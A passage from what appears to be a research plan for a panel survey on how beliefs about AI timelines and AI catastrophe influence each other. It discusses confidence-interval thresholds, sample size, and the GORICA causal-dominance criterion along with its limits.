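| No conclusion | The intervals are too wide, the questions changed meaning, answering the survey changed the link between the beliefs, or the evidence about speed didn't change timelines. |

"Close to zero" needs a definition, because a small panel will often miss real effects. With 264 people and five waves, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.16, which includes effects larger than most published ones. The plan could call γ or β close to zero only if its 90% confidence interval lay within ±0.07. If assuming equal lagged effects across waves improved precision as much as averaging two independent estimates would, a panel of 1,400 would have about a three in four chance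 of passing this test for a given effect whose true value was zero.

If usual levels correlate strongly and evidence about speed also raises fear, people have stable differences in outlook and also draw inferences. Researchers should then report both results. An old inference like Ada's would also make usual levels correlate, so the plan requires evidence from the experiment and the conditional forecasts before researchers attribute the correlation to a shared disposition.

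Researchers may also want to say which of two beliefs influences the other more. Sukpan and Kuiper (2023), in *How to Evaluate Causal Dominance Hypotheses in Lagged Effects Models*, recommend stating the expected order of the effects' sizes in advance, such as |γ| > |β|, and using a criterion called GORICA to measure how strongly the data support it. GORICA worked adequately in their simulations. They also apply it to a study of 2,105 Dutch adolescents. The original researchers had expected low self-esteem to predict depression more strongly than the reverse, but had only tested the effects and compared their sizes.

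GORICA compares the estimates, so it can't detect bias in them. In the example with noisy catastrophe answers, it would favour timelines as the stronger influence even though neither belief affected the other. The plan should therefore allow the comparison only after the checks on noise, wording and news.
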